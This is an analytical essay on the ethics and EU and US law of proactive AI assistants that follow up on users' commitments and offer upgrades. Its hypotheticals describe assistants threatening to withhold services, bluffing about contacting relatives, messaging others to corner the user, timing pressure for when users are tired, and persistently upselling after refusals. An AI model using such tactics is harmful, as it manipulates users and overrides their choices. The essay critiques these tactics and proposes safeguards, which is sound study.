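Some people want a stronger commitment and stake money on keeping their word. Suppose a user arranges on Monday for the assistant to give $25 of their money to charity if they haven't called by midnight on Friday. At nine on Friday evening, the assistant writes, "You'll lose $25 at midnight." The penalty raises the cost of refusing, but the message isn't a threat in Nozick's sense, because the user will lose the money under their own arrangement whether or not the assistant mentions it. If the assistant had invented the penalty that evening, the same message would be a threat.

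An advantage of a stake, money the user forfeits if they back out, over guilt is that the user knows in advance what backing out will cost. Suppose calling their brother is worth $20 to a user, but they dread it as much as losing $30. Without a stake, they won't call. With $25 at stake, calling is worth $45 to them, which outweighs the dread, so they call. If the brother then does something that makes them dread the call as much as losing $200, they can give up the $25 and not call. A $500 stake would force them to call in both situations, so a developer could reasonably cap the amount, particularly for people with little money.

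It also matters who receives the money. If the company keeps it, the company profits when users fail and has a reason to send reminders late or make the goals too hard. The assistant has to find out whether the user called. It can take their word, which makes lying easy, or read their phone records, which is a lot of surveillance to confirm a call to a brother.

### Employers and assistants that control accounts

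Suppose the user made Monday's promise to an assistant that their employer provides, and their manager can read its records. Even a plain reminder then carries some of the employer's authority, much as the doctor's role added to the pressure on the patient Faden, Beauchamp and King describe.

The moral baseline helps separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of such a record. If the employee promised to phone a client, the manager is entitled to know whether they did, so "I'll mark this as overdue at five" is only a warning about something the employee should expect anyway. The manager isn't entitled to know about the brother, so the same sentence about him would be a threat. Consent is also weaker at work. An employee who thinks that switching the assistant off would look bad has not freely agreed to its messages, even if they clicked "Accept".

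An assistant needs some power over the user before its threats are credible. A calendar alarm has none, but dots and Muse can connect to people's email and other services. An assistant with that access could refuse to order the groceries until the user called their brother. Under a predicted baseline, which compares a proposal with what would normally happen, this is a threat once the user expects the groceries every week. Neither company's description suggests that its product does this.

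Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, notes that most philosophical work since Nozick has explained coercion by how the victim's situation changes. An alternative is to start with the coercer and the powers that make threats possible. This is useful for software because developers can inspect and limit those powers before anyone is threatened. They could, for example, prevent the part of the system that follows up on commitments from cancelling bookings, withholding payments or writing to relatives. A user who wants their games locked until they have made a call could set that up themselves, with a way to cancel it.

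Limits on an assistant's outgoing actions would not stop it from bluffing, and a bluff can coerce anyone who believes it. An assistant without access to the sister's address could still get the user to make the call by claiming that it was about to write to her.

An assistant can also corner someone without threatening or lying to them. It might write to the brother, "Expect a call at seven," so that the user can no longer stay silent without disappointing him. Joel Rudinow gave a human example in 1978. A man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the man has still put her in a situation where the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. The obvious safeguard is to require the assistant to get the user's approval before it messages anyone else about a commitment.

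### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

In Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith describe manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They also rule out persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. They consider it a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or that would upset the person if they found out.

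This would flag the late message on Sunday, since an assistant could hardly tell the user that it had waited until they were tired. It would not clearly flag open nagging, which hides nothing. Other passages in the constitution cover nagging better: Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and Anthropic generally holds behaviour that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested behaviour. The higher standard would apply to most proactive messages. "Don't let me off" arguably counts as a request for the first few reminders about the brother, which would put them under the lower standard, but not as a request for a message to the sister.

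OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a new version organised around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent" and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". An assistant would fall short of that if it got the user to call their brother this week but left them unable to keep in touch with him without the assistant's help.

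Faithfulness to intent is harder to apply, because the user intended one thing on Monday and another on Saturday. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a subsection on how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what people want, which is relevant here. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show how to handle difficult cases. A user who asked not to be let off and then said "Drop it" would be a better example than most of them.

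Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and training does not always achieve it. Anthropic acknowledges this in the constitution itself.

### Whether people would endorse their reliance

Askell and Carlsmith's general test is whether people would "endorse on reflection" the way they rely on the AI. A user who needs a working program may have no interest in learning to write one, in which case relying on Claude is fine. That changes if they have said they want to improve their skills.

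One strength of the test is that it doesn't treat independence as valuable for everyone, so it accommodates people with poor memories or ADHD who need lasting help. It also allows different answers for different tasks. A user might be happy to let the assistant remember their brother's birthday but dislike finding that they only think of calling him when it prompts them.

The most serious objection is that dependence can itself produce the user's endorsement. After a year of reminders, the user may no longer keep their own list. Life without the assistant may then seem unmanageable, so they are sincere when they say they are glad to have it. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to a person's circumstances adaptive preferences. Research on chatbots gives some reason for this worry. In the fake-news study by Rani and colleagues, for example, some participants credited the AI with a skill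 they had not gained.

One reply is that the test concerns what people *would* endorse on reflection, which may differ from what they say now. A user might reconsider after learning that they used to call their brother every fortnight without help. This answers the objection in principle, but somebody then has to judge what the user would think if they knew more. The company could choose whichever answer suits its business. If the assistant makes the judgment instead, it may overrule people for their own good, and Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to avoid being paternalistic.

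The objection also goes too far if it discredits every preference shaped by experience. People who learn to read usually come to value reading, and nobody dismisses their opinion because learning to read shaped it. Dependence on an assistant may differ in how it affects people's options, since someone who can read is free to ignore books, but someone who has lost the habit of planning their week can't easily ignore the assistant. A user's endorsement of the assistant is therefore more convincing if they could stop using it.

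How the reliance began matters too. Suppose the user learns that the company chose its reminders because they increased return visits, and that the assistant discouraged the user from keeping a diary. If the user would then withdraw their approval, that approval did little to justify the reliance. This check can fail because a sufficiently dependent user might forgive anything.

Asking users at the start, and again later, whether they hope to manage without the reminders eventually avoids some of these problems. At the start they know little about the assistant, but it has not yet influenced them. A good time to ask again is after two weeks without it, when the initial inconvenience has passed. The break may itself change their answer, since people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues felt more capable after taking one.

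Neither answer is enough on its own. If the two agree, the user's view is probably not just a product of dependence. If someone who hoped in January to become independent says in June that they can't imagine coping alone, the assistant should not treat that as an ordinary change of mind. It could show them both answers and suggest a two-week break before asking again. It should also ask about the reminders and their tone separately, since a person can be glad to be reminded to call their brother and still object to the assistant saying it is disappointed in them.

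## What the law says about persistent and manipulative assistants

An assistant that tells a user it is disappointed in them may be manipulating them without breaking any law. Most of the relevant rules protect people as buyers or from serious harm, so they apply more readily to a sales pitch than to a reminder that uses guilt to get someone to call their brother.

Suppose the user of a free assistant says they want to run a half-marathon in May. The assistant offers a coaching plan for €20 a month, and the user declines. Over the next three weeks, it brings up the plan five more times, always presenting it as part of the goal: "You wanted to be ready by May. Shall I start the coaching plan?" None of these messages contains a lie or a threat, and the user can see that the assistant is selling something. But turning down the plan may start to feel like giving up on the race.

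### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI practices outright, and these bans have applied since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a company may not sell, supply or use an AI system that meets all three of these conditions:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distorted decision:** the technique aims to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
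- **Significant harm:** the decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each condition. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

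The upgrade messages might be purposefully manipulative, though they are neither subliminal nor deceptive. The Commission calls techniques purposefully manipulative when they undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. An assistant can break this rule even if people notice the technique, because they may still be unable to resist it.

Nobody has to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission's examples include a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn it better feedback from people, much as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions against serious harm.

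Authorities would normally judge whether a technique distorts decisions by its likely effect on an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider its effect on a particular person instead. This matters for an assistant that has learned when one user tends to say yes, because a message timed for that user might have no effect on most people.

The harm condition is the hardest to meet. A user who gives in and upgrades pays €240 a year and can cancel. The Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines also require a significant effect on each individual, so adding up many small losses is probably not enough. This would apply even if a million users each bought a plan they did not want, at a total loss of €240 million a year.

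Psychological harm counts too, and the Commission recognises that it can build up over time. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to consequences as serious as suicide. Someone who has merely stopped checking their diary would find it much harder to show significant harm.

The guidelines also give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers this lawful under Article 5 because the long-term benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort and the chatbot has no other hidden aim. By the same reasoning, Article 5 would probably allow a reminder that makes someone feel guilty for an evening but gets them to file their tax form, and it might even allow an invented deadline.

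Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must still distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm, but authorities need not show that it impaired an informed decision. Heavy debt can count as a specific social or economic situation, but loneliness does not, since anyone can experience it, and tiredness presumably does not either. If either ban covered an assistant that waits until a user is exhausted, it would therefore be the general ban on manipulation.

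### What counts as ordinary persuasion

The AI Act does not ban persuasion. In the Commission's account, persuasion means being open about one's aims, giving people accurate information and leaving them able to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when a company uses AI to personalise it.

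By this standard, the first offer of the coaching plan is ordinary persuasion, because it is relevant to the user's goal and easy to decline. Later offers could count as manipulation because of their timing. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is a system that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. An assistant that saved its offer for the evening after a bad training run would be doing something similar.

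A user's consent can count in an assistant's favour. The guidelines do not classify a language-learning system as manipulative if it uses subliminal techniques with the user's knowledge and free agreement. A user who says "Don't let me off" has likewise agreed to some pressure about the race, but hardly to repeated offers of a subscription.

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain.

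### Persistence in consumer law

The EU's older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, fits the upgrade messages better because it does not require significant harm. It also applies to companies outside the EU that target consumers there, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes, so an American company could not avoid it by running its assistant from California.

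Article 8 of the directive defines a practice as aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to make them take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken. "Undue influence" means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure.

Article 9 lists what authorities should consider when deciding whether a company has used any of these methods:

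- the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- exploiting a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, if the company knows about it
- excessive obstacles to using contractual rights, such as cancelling
- threats to take action that would be illegal

Persistence is therefore evidence of aggression but does not prove it. In the upgrade example, the assistant made five offers after a refusal and tied each one to something the user cared about. A court would still have to decide whether this significantly limited an average consumer's freedom to refuse, which is doubtful if refusing takes one tap. The case would be stronger if the assistant knew the user had just lost their job and told them the plan would restore their confidence.

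A list at the end of the directive bans certain practices in all circumstances, including "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, fax, email or other remote media. This ban is simpler to apply because nobody has to show that the messages changed the consumer's decision. An assistant's messages plausibly count as "other remote media", especially if they arrive as texts, and five offers after a clear no are both persistent and unwanted. The upgrade messages break this rule more clearly than any other discussed here.

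The directive does little for the tax-form user because it protects decisions about products, such as whether to buy, keep or cancel them, and filing a tax form is not such a decision. If the assistant asked about the form every day for a month but sold nothing, a consumer authority would struggle to find a purchase that the messages had distorted.

### Repeated requests on online platforms

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. It lists repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidance. The upgrade messages fit that description almost exactly, though Article 25 may not cover them.

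Article 25 probably does not apply to these assistants. It covers online platforms, which the law defines as services that spread their users' content to the public, such as social networks, whereas an assistant normally keeps its conversations private. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article also excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law. The directive covers commercial offers to consumers, so Article 25 would not apply to the upgrade even if the assistant were part of a social network.

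### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would close much of this gap. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive but keep its rules on aggressive practices. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions when the Commission proposed it. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the Act entered into force.

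According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 of the proposal would ban deceptive or manipulative design in any trader's online interface, whether or not the trader runs a platform. The proposal would also blacklist certain designs as always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. The Commission could itself fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread violations across the EU.

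The proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a decision that consumer law protects. The legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say this confirms an existing interpretation of the directive. The wording would help with messages that stop people from leaving but don't sell anything, such as the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied. An assistant that made someone feel guilty about switching it off would influence a protected decision. The wording would help less if someone felt guilty about missing a training run, because whether to run is still not a decision about a product.

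Sources disagree about how well the proposal would deal with assistants. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists AI agents that act on people's behalf among the problems the proposal tackles, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well from them. Rules for an agent that shops for someone would not necessarily limit what the agent writes to that person.

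Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, also argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an off switch for addictive features that illustrates this concern. It would help people who recognise a problem and look for the switch, but someone who depends on an assistant may do neither.

### American rules on companion chatbots

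The United States has no federal law specifically about chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Several of these laws follow California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also disclose that it is not human, suggest a break every three hours and avoid sexually explicit material.

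SB 243 covers a task-tracking assistant only if it is a companion chatbot, which the law defines as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. The law excludes bots used only for certain purposes, including customer service, a business's operations and some kinds of productivity work. An assistant that only managed a company's deadlines would probably be exempt. One with a name and a personality that asks after the user's daughter is harder to classify, because it may not be used only for those purposes. A company could still argue that such a product falls outside the law.

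The answer makes no difference for the upgrade, because SB 243 doesn't prohibit repeating an offer, and its strongest protections are for minors, while dots on personal plans and Muse are for adults.

The more relevant American law is the much older Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices of any kind. If the assistant falsely claimed that its free version could not help with a half-marathon, that would probably be deceptive. An honest offer is harder to challenge, however often the assistant repeats it. To call the offer unfair, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the offer's benefits do not outweigh it. A company would reply that users can avoid the injury by declining again.

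In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and the company now called SpaceXAI to explain how they assess the safety of their chatbots, limit harm to children and teenagers, and warn users and parents about the risks. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the companies now run task-tracking assistants, but the FTC's questions were about companionship.

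States have also sued companies. JCOTS lists Kentucky's January 2026 case against Character, which alleges that the company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company led people to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. In a separate case in California, Meta and YouTube were found liable for the addictive design of their social media services. None of these cases concerns an assistant that nags adults about their commitments, but they show that authorities can challenge a product's design under general laws, without a law about chatbots.

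### Rules for design features

The Virginia commission wants legislators to regulate chatbots by what they do, whatever companies call them. It argues that people also become attached to general-purpose chatbots, and that features such as flattery and obstacles to leaving can cause harm in any chatbot. It admits there is little evidence of cause and effect across the population, but concludes from the history of social media that waiting for conclusive evidence would leave people unprotected for too long.

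Virginia's legislators had already considered two bills and sent them to the commission for study instead of passing them. One defined a companion chatbot partly by whether it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions and keeps up a personal dialogue, which also describes a task-tracking assistant rather well. The other would have required companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk to them. Neither bill would have applied to tools that businesses use only internally.

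Several of the commission's recommendations would help people who use task-tracking assistants:

- **Easy exit:** leaving a chat or deleting an account should be no harder than staying.
- **Usage summaries:** users should be able to see how much they have used the chatbot.
- **Adjustable features:** riskier features, such as follow-on questions, should be off until the user turns them on.

The commission also recommends a break reminder every two hours, which would be almost useless here because the upgrade messages take a few seconds to read and arrive days apart. The commission designed its proposals mainly for long conversations, and none of them limits how often a chatbot may message a user first or requires it to respect an earlier refusal.

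China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules published for comment in December 2025. The draft covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. It would bar providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and require them to respond when users show signs of excessive dependence and to let people leave companionship services easily. The draft is not binding, and because these provisions concern emotional attachment, they would fit an assistant that pleads with users to stay better than one that users rely on to manage their schedules.

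### How small changes affect the upgrade example

The table shows how three existing laws would probably apply to different versions of the half-marathon example. These are readings of the legal texts, and a court could disagree.

| What the assistant does | AI Act, Article 5 | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | FTC Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the €20 plan once | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
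| Offers it five more times after a refusal | Probably allowed, because the harm is small | Probably banned as persistent and unwanted | Probably allowed |
| Falsely claims that the free version cannot help | Probably allowed, because the harm is small | Banned as misleading | Probably banned as deceptive |
| Pressures a user it knows is deep in debt into buying €3,000 of coaching | Possibly banned | Probably banned as aggressive | Possibly banned as unfair |
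| Nags daily about training but sells nothing | Allowed unless serious harm is likely | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The legal position would change again if an employer provided the assistant. An employee using it for work is generally not acting as a consumer, so the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive would not protect them, and many American chatbot laws exempt internal business tools. Article 5 of the AI Act protects people at work as well as consumers, but only from significant harm. An employee whose assistant prompts them about the sales figures every morning would probably have to rely on employment or data protection law instead.
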